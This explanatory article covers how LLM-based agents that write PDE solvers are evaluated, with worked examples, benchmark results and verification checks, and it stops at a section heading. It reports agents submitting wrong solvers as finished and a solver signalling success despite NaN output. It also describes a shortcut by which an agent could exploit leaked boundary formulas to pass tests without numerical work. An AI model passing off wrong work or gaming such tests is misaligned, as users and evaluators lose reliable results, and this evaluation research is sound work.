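# How autonomous AI systems for scientific computing are evaluated and how their failures are traced to a stage

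## What these systems do and what there is to measure

Autonomous systems for scientific computing use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, to solve numerical problems from physics and engineering. A user describes the problem, often in ordinary language. The system then picks a numerical method, writes the code, runs it, examines the output and decides whether to try again. This work used to require training in both mathematics and programming. A user without that training cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one, so it matters whether the answers can be tested in some other way.

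### Equations, grids and solvers

Most of the problems are partial differential equations (PDEs). A PDE relates a quantity, such as the temperature in an engine block or the air pressure around a wing, to its rates of change over space and often time. Solving one also requires knowing what happens at the edges of the region (the boundary conditions) and, if the quantity changes over time, its initial values. Hardly any PDEs of practical interest have solutions that can be written as formulas, so scientists and engineers compute approximations.

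A computer cannot store a temperature at infinitely many points, so a discretisation replaces the PDE with a finite set of algebraic equations, sometimes with millions of unknowns. The simplest method, finite differences, uses the values at grid points as the unknowns and approximates each derivative from neighbouring values. The finite element method, common in structural engineering, divides the region into small cells and approximates the solution on each with a simple polynomial. The program that builds and solves the equations is called the solver.

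### One problem, worked through

Take a rod whose ends stay at temperature zero and which takes in heat along its length. In suitable units its steady temperature u(x) satisfies

−u″(x) = f(x) for 0 < x < 1, with u(0) = u(1) = 0,

where f is the heat supply. (With only one variable this is strictly an ordinary differential equation. It is the one-dimensional case of Poisson's equation, a standard PDE.)

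The easiest way to get a test case with a known answer for a solver is to start from the answer. If we choose u(x) = sin(πx), differentiating twice shows that the heat supply f(x) = π² sin(πx) produces it. A solution chosen this way is called a manufactured solution. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, recommends the technique for finding coding mistakes, partly because it works even for equations that nobody can solve directly. Here sin(πx) is the reference solution, the trusted answer, exact or very accurate, to which we compare the solver's output.

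The usual finite-difference method divides the rod into intervals of length h and replaces −u″ at each interior grid point with (−u(x−h) + 2u(x) − u(x+h))/h². With h = 0.1 there are nine interior points and nine linear equations. For this f, one can work out by hand what a correct program returns. The formula multiplies sin(πx) by 2(1 − cos πh)/h², while exact differentiation multiplies it by π². At h = 0.1 these factors are 9.789 and 9.870, so the computed temperature is too high by a factor of 1.0083 at every interior point. The largest error, at the midpoint, is 0.0083. At h = 0.05 it is 0.0021.

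This gap between the computed solution and the true one is the discretisation error. Halving h divided it by about 4, or 2², so the error shrinks in proportion to h². The exponent, 2, is the convergence order, and it matches what theory predicts for this formula. For any two grids, the observed order is the logarithm of the ratio of the errors divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the spacings.

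The relative L2 error is the root-mean-square difference between the computed and reference solutions over the grid points, divided by the root-mean-square of the reference solution. In this example it is also 0.0083, because the computed solution is the reference times a constant. The average of this error over a set of test cases is called nRMSE.

The residual is what is left over when the computed solution is put back into the equation. It is attractive because it needs no reference solution, but its size depends on which equation is used. Putting the nine computed values back into the nine algebraic equations leaves only rounding error, even though the temperature is off by 0.0083. Roy uses the word in this sense, to check whether a routine that solves the algebraic equations step by step has finished. The smooth curve 1.0083 sin(πx) passes through the same values, but putting it into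 the original differential equation leaves a residual of as much as 0.082, compared with a heat supply that peaks at 9.87.

Runtime is another measure. Solving nine equations takes negligible time, but in three dimensions each halving of h multiplies the number of unknowns by eight, so a more accurate solution takes noticeably longer. Timing a program fairly also takes care. The public test program in *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark for physics code on graphics processors, builds a problem from a manufactured field on a grid of 256 × 256 × 256 cells. It discards three warm-up calls and reports the fastest of the next five. The scoring program, which the agents cannot read, changes the geometry and the random seed, so a solver that had stored the public answer would fail.

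### Code that runs and is wrong

Two versions of the rod solver each contain one small mistake. One uses π instead of π² in the heat supply. The other sets the right-hand temperature to zero one grid point too early. Both run without an error message.

| Spacing h | Correct solver: largest error | π for π²: midpoint value | π for π²: largest error | End one point early: largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
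| 0.1 | 0.0083 | 0.3209 | 0.679 | 0.309 |
| 0.05 | 0.0021 | 0.3190 | 0.681 | 0.156 |
| 0.025 | 0.0005 | 0.3185 | 0.682 | 0.078 |

Comparison with the reference solution reveals both mistakes. The misplaced end cuts the convergence order from 2 to 1, and the missing factor leaves an error that does not shrink at all. Salari and Knupp argue in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* that the procedure can identify any coding mistake that affects the order. Roy ranks the order test as the most rigorous evidence that a code is right, followed by a check that the error shrinks at all, a check that the error is small, and an expert's opinion that the output looks correct.

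Without the reference solution, the missing factor is much harder to detect. The midpoint values converge, and the change from one grid to the next shrinks by a factor of four, as it would for a correct solver. But they converge to the temperature of a rod that receives about a third of the intended heat. Checking the program's own residual wouldn't help either, because the program would compute it with the same wrong f.

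In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos (2026) ran this kind of experiment on a realistic problem, the electric field around an electrode in heart tissue. Dovelos put five plausible one-line bugs, one at a time, into a correct solver, and all five versions converged as the grid became finer. One of them treated a grounded boundary as insulating and gave an impedance only about 0.2% from the true value, close enough that few people would have checked it further. A run that finishes without an error message but returns a wrong result is called a silent failure.

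Engineers knew of this danger long before language models wrote code. In August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian offshore platform, sank in a fjord when one of its internal walls gave way under water pressure. The total loss was about $700 million. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues explain in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (2000) that the wall lacked steel ties at the critical point because a finite element analysis had seriously underestimated the shear force there, while the design rules overestimated the wall's strength. The designers had used the software to check several thousand locations under several hundred load cases, but these checks did not identify the ends of that wall as critical.

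### The loop and its three stages

Suppose a user wants the temperature of the same rod to within one part in a million and does not know the answer. An autonomous system might propose second-order finite differences with h = 0.1, then write the program and run it. When it runs the program again with h = 0.05, the midpoint value moves from 1.0083 to 1.0021. If the error falls fourfold with each halving of h, the remaining error is about a third of that change, or 0.0021, which is far too large. The system therefore revises its plan. The same formula would need about 900 intervals to reach the required accuracy, while a fourth-order formula, which also averages f over neighbouring points, would need 26.

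Real systems usually divide this work among several copies of a language model with different instructions. The prompts, tools and control loop around the model are called its scaffold. In *Re4* (2025), a Consultant suggests solution plans, a Programmer picks one and codes it, and a Reviewer comments on the code and its results, after which the Programmer revises. In *GRAFT-ATHENA* (Toscano, Chai and Karniadakis, 2026), the successor to a system called ATHENA, a Strategy team chooses the method, an Implementation team turns it into running code, and an Advisor team scores the outcome and revises the choice. *AutoNumerics* (2026) adds a selection step before any code is written, in which one agent proposes several schemes and another ranks them. The same three stages are recognisable in all of these designs, under different names.

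In the proposal stage, the system chooses the numerical method, meaning the equations, discretisation, solver and settings. If the method is wrong, implementing it correctly does not help. *AutoPDE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the conjugate gradient method, a fast solver for a well-behaved type of algebraic equations called symmetric positive-definite. The Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a single frequency, produces equations of another type, and the solver diverges on them. A poor method can also use much more computing time for little gain in accuracy. The paper reports simulations of a slotted disk that a rotating flow carries once round and should return unchanged. With a first-order scheme, refining the grid from 96 to 256 points a side made the simulation take roughly 18 times as long and reduced the relative error only from 1.19 to 0.95. A fifth-order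 scheme reached an error of 0.46 on the coarser grid.

The implementation stage turns the method into code and runs it. The code may crash, but a more troublesome failure is semantic drift, in which the program does something other than what the plan called for. The rod solver with its end in the wrong place is a small example, because the plan called for second-order accuracy and the code delivers only first-order. Dovelos also tested solvers that language models had written from scratch. One, from the open model Qwen 3.8, stored the boundary values but never used them in the equations, so every interior value was zero, yet its results still converged smoothly as the grid became finer. Another solver from the same model returned "not a number" throughout but ended with exit code 0, which indicates success.

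In the diagnosis stage, the system reads the results, judges them and decides what to change. It can miss a fault or blame the wrong cause. *Solver to System* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.7 passed an invalid solver for the wave equation because the saved values matched the expected ones within tolerance, although the simulator already contained a spurious force. In another run, an older model, Gemini 2.5, correctly rejected a solver for Burgers' equation (a simple model of shock waves) but blamed the formula for the shock's speed, which was correct, and overlooked the flipped sign that had caused the problem.

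Mistakes of the second sort are easy to make because the same symptom can have different causes, as *Training Numerical Intelligence via Auto-Diagnosis and Skill Discovery* (2026) points out. A solution may blow up because the code has a flipped sign or because the plan set too long a time step. Mistakes of the first sort are common even with recent models. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) tested six models on finite element tasks, in two scaffolds that let the models run and revise their code. In 249 of the 1,020 runs, the agent submitted a wrong program as finished.

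### The solver, the system and the reward

An evaluation of all this may be judging any of three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One thing to measure is the solver, a single program with an error, a convergence order and a runtime. All the measurements on the rod evaluate the solver, as do the comparisons with reference solutions in CodePDE, a framework in which language models write whole PDE solvers.

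An evaluation can also measure the system that wrote the solver. One good program does not show that the system is reliable, since the next attempt may fail. Hamdi and colleagues give the example of a system that succeeds in three of five attempts at a task, a success rate of 60%. The estimated chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 100%, and that all three succeed is 10%. Which number matters depends on whether the user can recognise the good attempt. The score also depends on both the model and the scaffold. Dong and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 191 problems and got a pass rate of 22.0% in a plain coding scaffold and 54.5% in their own.

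The third is the reward, the number that a system assigns to an attempt and uses to choose its next one. In GRAFT-ATHENA, the Advisor team computes the reward from quantities such as the relative L2 error and the elapsed time. The system stores it with the problem and the method, and becomes more likely to choose high-reward methods for similar problems. An error in the reward will therefore affect later attempts as well as misreport the current one. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which concerns agents that improve machine-learning models for scientific tasks, uses a separate evaluation agent to compute the score with the benchmark's own code, on data that the working agent never sees. An auditing agent also checks each run for attempts to game the result.

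### Three views of how to judge

There is no settled way to combine these measurements. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (Wan, Zhang and Sun, 2026) reviews the existing benchmarks and finds that none yet covers the whole path from choosing a method through implementation, diagnosis and correction to a final numerical check. For now, people lean towards one of three views.

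There are three views on how to judge a solver. The first is that a solver can be trusted if it reproduces known answers accurately and fast enough, and that nothing else matters. The second is that the problems worth solving have no known answer, so a solver should be judged by checks that don't need one, such as residuals, grid refinement and guaranteed error bounds. The third is that a final number cannot show whether the method was sound, so a judge should grade the method against a rubric, a written list of criteria with marks for each.

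Researchers disagree about how far success on problems with known answers carries over to problems without them, and about how much a small residual or clean convergence in a refinement study proves. They also disagree about whether a sensible method deserves credit when the code implements it incorrectly. These disagreements involve several questions of fact: whether failures mostly start in the choice of method or in the code, whether an agent's log is enough to locate them, how often agents notice that their own results are wrong, and whether an attempt with a high reward has actually solved the problem.

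## Scoring solvers against a known answer, for accuracy and speed

A solver can be scored against a known answer whatever method it uses, and a plausible explanation doesn't affect the score. Anyone who repeats the comparison measures the same error, and nearly the same runtime on the same machine. The comparison also exposes mistakes that other checks miss, such as the missing factor of π in the rod solver.

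Reading a solver's code is a poor substitute for checking its results, because two correct programs can look very different and still give the same solution. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests on fluid simulation, therefore ignores how closely a Python solver resembles a model answer and accepts any algorithm whose results are accurate and converge.

In this test, the agent must not see the reference solution, and that solution must be considerably more accurate than the programs under test.

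### Averaging the error over many cases

*CodePDE* (Li, Marwah and colleagues, 2025) was an early large test of this kind. It tested 16 language models on five families of equations: advection (a shape carried along unchanged), Burgers' equation, reaction–diffusion (a substance that spreads while it reacts), the compressible Navier–Stokes equations for gas flow, and Darcy flow (fluid seeping through porous material). Each family had 100 test cases drawn from public datasets. Each model received a description of the equation and an empty Python function to fill in, and wrote 32 programs per family. With up to four rounds of debugging, the share of programs that ran rose from 41% to 84%. The reported result was for the most accurate of the 32, which a user could not have identified without reference solutions.

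Their main score is

nRMSE = (1/S) Σ ‖u⁽ˢ⁾ − û⁽ˢ⁾‖₂ / ‖u⁽ˢ⁾‖₂,

where S is the number of test cases, u⁽ˢ⁾ is the reference solution of case s and û⁽ˢ⁾ is the program's output. Each term is the relative L2 error of one case, so a case with large values counts no more than a case with small ones. A program that returns zeros everywhere scores exactly 1. On Darcy flow, the best of 32 programs from DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.00, as did the best from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Like any average, the score can also hide a disaster: a solver with an error of 0.001 on 99 cases and 1 on the last has an nRMSE of only 0.011.

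Li and colleagues also tested convergence and measured runtime. The convergence test repeatedly halves the grid spacing and checks that successive solutions differ less and less. A wrong program can pass it, as the missing factor showed, but the result does give some information about the method. GPT-4o mini's programs failed the test only 8.6% of the time, a low rate mostly due to the model sticking to simple first-order schemes. They measured runtime on a single graphics card, with a cut-off of 20 minutes for three of the families and 40 minutes for gas flow and reaction–diffusion.

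In a final refinement step, every model received the most accurate programs found so far for each family, with their scores, and tried to improve them. The table compares the best results with handwritten solvers.

| Equation family | Hand-written solver, nRMSE | Best refined solver, nRMSE | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advection | 1.03 × 10⁻³ | 8.24 × 10⁻⁴ | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Burgers | 3.55 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.06 × 10⁻⁴ | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
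| Reaction–diffusion | 2.29 × 10⁻³ | 1.74 × 10⁻² | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Compressible Navier–Stokes | 1.89 × 10⁻² | 1.31 × 10⁻² | o3 |
| Darcy flow | 4.80 × 10⁻³ | 4.78 × 10⁻³ | Gemini 2.0 Flash |

The refined solvers had lower error than the hand-written ones on four of the five families. Their error on Burgers' equation was less than a third of the hand-written solver's, while Darcy flow was practically a tie. The last column is not a ranking of models, since all 16 started from the same few programs.

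The one loss, on the reaction–diffusion equation, occurred because the hand-written solver used an exact formula for the reaction part and the models did not. When Li and colleagues put the formula into the prompt, the error of o4-mini's best solver fell from 0.144 to 0.0017, slightly below the hand-written solver's.

### A hidden answer and three gates

Li and colleagues report errors and runtimes but set no threshold for an acceptable result. *PDEAgent-Bench* (May 2026) uses the same kind of measurement to pass or fail each solver. It contains 645 problems from 11 families, including heat flow, waves, elastic deformation and viscous flow, on 14 kinds of region, from a square to the outline of a gear. The solver must use a particular finite element library, a package of ready-made routines for that method. All 645 problems have a version for DOLFINx, 510 for Firedrake and 313 for deal.II.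 The first two libraries work from Python, while deal.II requires C++.

The agent receives the equation, the region, the coefficients, the boundary and initial data, a guide to the library and the grid on which to report the solution. It chooses the mesh, the type of element, the time steps and the method for solving the algebraic equations. The evaluator withholds the reference solution and the limits on error and runtime. The submitted program runs on a machine without internet access and must pass three checks, called gates, in a fixed order. It must first finish and return output in the right format, then have a relative L2 error within the error limit, and finally have a runtime within the time limit.

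For 536 of the problems, the reference is a manufactured solution, which the evaluator can compute exactly from a formula. The other 109 have no formula, so the reference is a much finer numerical run. This reference has its own error, which can shift a submission's measured error by up to the same amount. To keep the reference error small, the benchmark's designers solved each of these problems at three resolutions. They dropped any problem where the second refinement changed the solution as much as the first had, or where the coarsest and finest runs differed by 5% or more.

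This appears to have worked. The first refinement changed the solution by a median relative difference of 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, and the second by 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. If the changes keep shrinking at that rate, the remaining error is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 1% of the typical error limit for these problems. Agreement between resolutions doesn't rule out a coding mistake in the reference program, but the same software had a median error of only 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ on the 536 problems with known formulas, so a major mistake is unlikely.

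The limits come from a separate baseline run, in which a sensibly configured solver tackles each problem once. If its error is e_base and its runtime is t_base, then

error limit = max(10 × e_base, 10⁻⁶) and time limit = 3 × t_base.

If the baseline has an error of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and takes 4 seconds, the limits are 2 × 10⁻³ and 12 seconds. A program with an error of 1.5 × 10⁻³ that takes 11 seconds passes. A far more accurate program that takes 13 seconds fails, and so does a program that takes 1 second but has an error of 2.1 × 10⁻³.

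Tying the limits to a baseline adjusts them to the difficulty of each problem. A single fixed error limit would be trivial to meet for smooth heat flow and perhaps impossible for a fast flow with thin layers. The error limit has a floor of 10⁻⁶ because the baseline is sometimes almost exact, with an error as small as 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, and a limit of ten times that would be unreasonably strict. The floor sets the limit for 155 problems.

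The rule works less well when the baseline is far from the reference. The median error limit is 2.3 × 10⁻³, which is reasonably strict. But on the hardest problem without a formula, the baseline differs from the reference by 4.9%, so the limit is 0.49 and a solution off by nearly half would pass. The paper describes such cases as rare and suggests a cap for future versions.

### How much slack the limits allow

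Allowing ten times the error can greatly reduce the computation a solver needs. A second-order method can then use a grid spacing √10 ≈ 3.2 times larger, which reduces the number of unknowns by a factor of about 32 in three dimensions and 10 in two. In general, the factor is 10^(d/p) for a method of order p in d dimensions, so for a fourth-order method in three dimensions it is only 5.6.

*PDEAgent-Bench* allows ten times the baseline's error because, it argues, a limit of twice that error would fail efficient solvers that use a slightly coarser grid. The pass rate depends on this convention, but the ranking of the top models is fairly robust to it. With error multipliers from 2 to 100, the three best models stayed in the same order, although all of them passed more problems as the limit loosened. Changing the time multiplier to anything from 1 to 5 moved each model's pass rate by at most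 four percentage points.

Somasekharan and colleagues use a much looser threshold. They give full marks for accuracy if the normalised mean squared error, which is the square of the relative L2 error, is at most 10%. This allows a relative L2 error of up to √0.1 ≈ 0.32. They also require the error to decrease as the grid is refined and the time step is reduced.

The rod solver that sets the right-hand temperature to zero one grid point too early would get full marks under this threshold. At h = 0.1 its relative L2 error is 0.25, which gives a normalised mean squared error of 6.5%, and the error shrinks as the grid is refined. Limiting the relative L2 error to ten times the correct solver's, or 0.083, would reject it. Somasekharan and colleagues defend their threshold as normal engineering practice and support it with a sensitivity analysis. It may well be appropriate for a rough first estimate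 of a complicated flow, but it is less suited to finding coding mistakes.

Even with this tolerance, the best model solved only about 14% of the 24 Python tasks. The models tested dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pass rates from different benchmarks can't sensibly be compared, because the models, problems and limits differ.

### Pass rates in spring 2026

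In the main experiment of *PDEAgent-Bench*, each system submitted one program per problem and could not run it before submitting. Five were plain language models. The other three, CodePDE and the general coding agents OpenHands and Mini-SWE, were scaffolds around GPT-5.4.

| System | DOLFINx (645 problems) | Firedrake (510) | deal.II (313) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.1% | 32.4% | 32.3% |
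| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.8% | 45.9% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.0% | 38.0% | 19.2% |
| CodePDE with GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 25.3% | 24.6% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.4 | 43.6% | 28.8% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 23.4% | 22.9% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Mini-SWE with GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 12.9% | 0.0% |

All of these models were available by May 2026 and have stronger successors now, so the figures probably understate what current systems can do. The single-shot rule also lowers the scores. When GPT-5.4 had three attempts, with feedback on each failure, its pass rate on DOLFINx rose from 46.0% to 59.8%. The scaffold built by Dong and colleagues more than doubled a model's pass rate, but the scaffolds here add nothing. The single-shot rule may explain the difference, because much of a scaffold's value comes from running the code and responding to the result.

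Gemini 3.1 Pro scores highest on DOLFINx, but it isn't clearly the best model. Of all 1,468 combinations of problem and library, Claude Opus 4.7 passed about 630 and Gemini about 615.

The choice of library has a large effect on the pass rate. The three columns cover different mixtures of problems, but all include the same 50 heat-flow problems, with the same equations and references. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of these with DOLFINx, 76% with Firedrake and none with deal.II. Because the model and the problems were the same, a low pass rate may reflect trouble with one library's commands as much as poor numerical judgement. A user who can choose the library could get a very different success rate from the same model.

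Some submissions also fail by a small margin. The paper examines four from Gemini 3.1 Pro, including one for a substance that drifts and spreads in a moving fluid. Its error was 9.92 × 10⁻⁴ against a limit of 9.02 × 10⁻⁴, and it used 2 of the 31 seconds available. A grid of 68 cells a side instead of 64 would have brought the error under the limit, even if the error fell only with the square of the grid spacing.

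Another submission computed the deformation of an elastic quarter-disk with an error 35 times smaller than the limit, but took 7.5 seconds when 4.8 were allowed. It used quadratic elements, whose error normally shrinks with the cube of the grid spacing. A grid three times coarser, with about a ninth of the cells, should still have met the error limit and very likely the time limit too.

In both cases the method was sound, but the agent had to guess the resolution because it did not know the limits, and it guessed badly. An engineer who commissions a simulation would normally say how accurate it needs to be, so this part of the test is harder than real work.

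In the same four examples, the answers may not be well hidden, because the boundary data given to the agent use the same formula as the hidden solution. In one problem, about waves on a disk of radius 0.4, the agent is given the boundary value as exp(−(x−0.5)² − (y−0.5)²), which is also the solution inside the disk. This expression equals the constant 0.852 everywhere on the boundary, so the formula reveals far more than the problem requires.

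An agent could guess that the formula for the boundary values also holds inside the domain, check the guess by differentiating it and comparing the result with the given source term, and return an exact answer almost instantly. This would be valid mathematics, but little evidence of the agent's ability to solve problems numerically. Gemini submitted ordinary finite element programs in these examples, but the three gates could not distinguish such programs from the shortcut. Supplying the boundary values as plain numbers would make the shortcut much harder to find.

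### Comparing speed at equal accuracy

The time gate measures how long the finished solver runs. "Efficiency" can also mean the time a solver needs to reach a given error, or the time and money the agent spends writing it. A solver can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

Runtime alone is misleading because anyone can speed up a solver by coarsening its grid, which makes it less accurate. In the reaction–diffusion results of Li and colleagues, o4-mini's best unaided solver ran about seven times as fast as the hand-written one (192 seconds versus 1,330), but its error was 63 times larger. After receiving the exact formula, o4-mini wrote a solver that was about as accurate as the hand-written one and took 1,222 seconds, or 8% less time.

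Researchers often made this mistake in an older line of work, which trains neural networks to replace all or part of a conventional solver. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every article that used machine learning to solve an equation from fluid mechanics or a related field and compared its speed with that of a standard method. They left out physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique, because it was already known to be slower. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster.

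They then checked each claim against two rules. The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal runtime, and the standard method must be efficient for that equation. Without the first rule, they note, a method run at low accuracy could appear orders of magnitude faster than the same method run at high accuracy. Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, two more were doubtful, and 14 were fair. The fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

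The grading relied on McGreivy and Hakim's own judgement of which methods count as efficient, so they also reran ten of the results against stronger baselines. The stronger baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the original one in nine of the ten, and it beat the neural network in seven. One highly cited article had reported that a network was a thousand times faster than a standard solver run on a 64 × 64 grid. When McGreivy and Hakim used a different method on a 7 × 7 grid, the network was still faster, but by at most about ten times.

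Both rules apply equally to solvers written by agents. Under the first, the time limit in *PDEAgent-Bench* is an unfair comparison, because the baseline may be ten times more accurate than the submission. The baseline in the earlier example needs 4 seconds for an error of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If it is a second-order method in three dimensions and were also allowed an error of 2 × 10⁻³, it would need about 32 times fewer unknowns. Assuming runtime is proportional to the number of unknowns, it would finish in about 0.13 seconds, and the 12-second limit is about 95 times longer than that. The limit is acceptable for excluding impractically slow programs, but passing it is not evidence that a solver is fast.

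The second rule matters for accuracy too. Besides their hand-written solvers, Li and colleagues tested two general-purpose packages, Dedalus and py-pde. On reaction–diffusion, the best refined program had an error 3 times smaller than Dedalus's and 13 times smaller than py-pde's, but 7.6 times larger than the hand-written solver's. This was the study's only clear defeat, and it would have looked like a success if the packages had been the only baselines.

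A better measure is how long a solver takes to reach a given error. To find this, the evaluator runs the solver at several resolutions, plots error against runtime, and reads off the time at that error. This works only if the evaluator can change the solver's resolution. The solvers in CodePDE take their grid from the input, so the method would work for them, but those in PDEAgent-Bench choose their own mesh, so each submission gives only one point on the plot.

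### What the agent costs

Writing the solver with a language model also costs money, though usually little. Li and colleagues put the cost of the full procedure for one equation family, including repeated sampling and debugging, at under $5 in most cases. The single-shot runs of *PDEAgent-Bench* took 11,744 calls to eight systems and cost about $505 in total.

Systems differ greatly in cost. OpenHands cost $153 for its 1,468 calls, while GPT-5.4 on its own cost $59 and passed more problems. The cost per passing solver was about 32 cents for OpenHands, 11 cents for GPT-5.4 and 7 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Somasekharan and colleagues had agents set up complete fluid simulations, the average run cost $6.56 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $0.42 with GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also succeeded more often.

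These prices per passing solver apply only if someone can tell which solvers pass. For a user with a new problem, one unnoticed wrong result could easily cost more than the whole experiment.

The more often a solver will run, the more its speed matters relative to the time the agent spends writing it. The total time is the writing time plus the number of runs multiplied by the time per run. If an extra hour of the agent's work saves a minute per run, it takes 60 runs to recover that hour. The extra work may be worthwhile for a design study with thousands of variants, but not for a single calculation. McGreivy and Hakim make the same point about neural networks, where speed comparisons usually leave out the time needed to generate the training data and train the network.

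### How far the test problems resemble real ones

*PDEAgent-Bench* acknowledges that problems built mainly from manufactured solutions may not reflect industrial work, such as large three-dimensional simulations in which a fluid and a structure affect each other. It adds that passing the benchmark does not qualify a solver for engineering use.

Low scores on these artificial problems are more informative than high ones. A system that often gets textbook equations wrong on simple regions is unlikely to do better on an aircraft wing. But a high score may not carry over to industrial problems, partly because those are bigger and combine more physics, and partly because manufactured solutions tend to be unusually smooth. The four manufactured solutions that the paper prints are all built from sines, cosines and exponentials.

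Smooth solutions are easier to compute. On an L-shaped region, the solution of an ordinary heat-flow problem usually has a singularity at the inner corner, where the temperature gradient grows without bound. Standard methods converge slowly there unless the grid is much finer near the corner. If the problem's designer starts from a smooth formula for the solution, there is no singularity, and a uniform grid works as well as it would on a square. An agent that did not know about corner singularities could pass this test and then get a poor answer on the same region with a realistic heat supply. The 109 problems without formulas can include such features, but they make up only a sixth of the benchmark, and their reference solutions are the least certain.

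## Checking a solver when no answer is known

Engineers usually have no formula to compare a result with, as when they compute the temperature of a real L-shaped component. The best argument for checks that need no reference solution is that they test the actual run, with its real geometry and heat supply. On the L-shape, repeating the calculation on finer grids would reveal slow convergence near the inner corner, which a test with a smooth manufactured solution would miss.

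Numerical analysts developed these checks long before language models wrote code, and many still apply them by hand. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) estimates that doing so takes two to four hours per problem. A program that did the same work would give users without training in numerical analysis much of the same protection.

### Before the run: well-posedness and stability

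A problem is well-posed if it has exactly one solution and small changes in the data change that solution only slightly. The rod problem fails this test if both ends are insulated. If the heat supply doesn't add up to zero, the temperature never settles, so there is no steady solution. If it does, adding any constant to one solution gives another. A program may return plausible temperatures in either case.

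Small changes in the data can also have enormous effects. Suppose we measure the temperature of a cooling rod and want to know what it was slightly earlier. In suitable units, a ripple of the form sin(10πx) shrinks by a factor of about 19,000 in a time of 0.01. Running the equation backwards enlarges it by the same factor, so a measurement error of 0.0001 in that ripple becomes an error of 1.9, which a finer grid would not reduce.

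Stability is a property of the numerical scheme. For heat spreading along the rod over time, the simplest scheme computes each new temperature directly from the neighbouring old ones. It is stable only if the time step is at most h²/2, which is 0.005 when h = 0.1. With a step of 0.006, the scheme multiplies a zigzag error by about −1.34 at each step, so after 100 steps the error is more than 5 trillion times larger. *AutoNumerics* reports that a central-difference solver taken from the internet and run without stability safeguards had an nRMSE of 7 × 10¹² on the advection equation.

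Stability also matters for accuracy. Lax and Richtmyer published a theorem in 1956 showing that, for a well-posed linear problem, a scheme that approximates the right equation converges to the true solution if and only if it is stable.

### After the run: balances, refinement and residuals

A conservation check compares what enters a system with what leaves and what stays inside. With a heat supply of π² sin(πx), the rod takes in 2π ≈ 6.28 units of heat, and in the steady state the same amount must flow out of its ends. If the flow changes over time, the check must also count what accumulates inside. In *CFD Forge*, Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani (2026) simulated a supersonic flow over a step in which 16% less gas was leaving the channel than entering it. The difference was accumulating behind a moving shock, and once they counted it, the totals agreed to within 6 parts in 10¹¹. They point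 out that this agreement shows the program has accounted for all the gas, but does not show whether the flow is accurate.

For a grid-refinement check, we solve the problem with spacings h, h/2 and h/4 and compare the results. The correct rod solver gives midpoint temperatures of 1.0083, 1.0021 and 1.0005. The change shrinks about fourfold, from 0.0062 to 0.0015, so the observed order is 2. A third of the last change, 0.0005, estimates the remaining error without using the reference solution, and it matches the actual error. This check is stricter than the convergence test in CodePDE, which only requires the changes to shrink.

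Comparing results on two grids is a weak check if the grids are too similar. *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out whole fluid-flow studies, from research idea to draft paper. To check a result, the system adds about 10% more cells near walls and 5% elsewhere, and calls for a fuller analysis only if the result changes by more than 5%. With a second-order method, making the spacing 10% finer removes only about 17% of the error, so a result could change by 5% and still be off by 29%. If the system halved the spacing instead, a 5% change would imply an error of about 7%.

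For the residual check, write the equation as Au = f, where A is the operation applied to the exact solution u, and let û be the computed solution. The residual is r = f − Aû. If the equation is linear, the error e = u − û solves the same equation with the residual as its source, Ae = r. For the rod, the error is at most the residual divided by π², with both measured by their root-mean-square size. At h = 0.1 the residual peaks at 0.082, and dividing by π² gives 0.0083, the same error found earlier by comparison with the reference. With such a bound, the residual check can guarantee a certain accuracy.

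*AutoNumerics* relies on residuals when it has nothing better. It has three error measures:

- If the exact solution is known, it uses the relative L2 error.
- If not, it uses the relative residual, ‖Aû − f‖ / (‖f‖ + 10⁻¹²).
- If the solution is known only through a relation that it must satisfy, F(u) = 0, it uses the size of F(û) divided by a reference size.

The tiny constant prevents division by zero, but it makes the relative residual useless for an equation with no source term. If f = 0, a residual of 10⁻⁶ becomes a relative residual of a million.

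The system also runs each solver on a coarse grid before a fine one, to find syntax errors and arrays of the wrong shape using little compute. Once the program works, the system moves it to the fine grid, treats any failure there as instability and adjusts the time step. It allows four repair attempts on the coarse grid and six on the fine one, then discards the code and starts again. Although the system has computed both solutions, it doesn't use them for a refinement check, such as estimating a convergence order.

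The published results give little evidence of how well the residual substitutes for a known answer. Of the 24 problems tested, 19 had exact solutions, and on 11 of these the relative L2 error was 10⁻⁶ or less. Two failed badly, with errors of 0.61 on a fourth-order equation and 0.98 on a five-dimensional Helmholtz equation.

### A solver that converges to half the right answer

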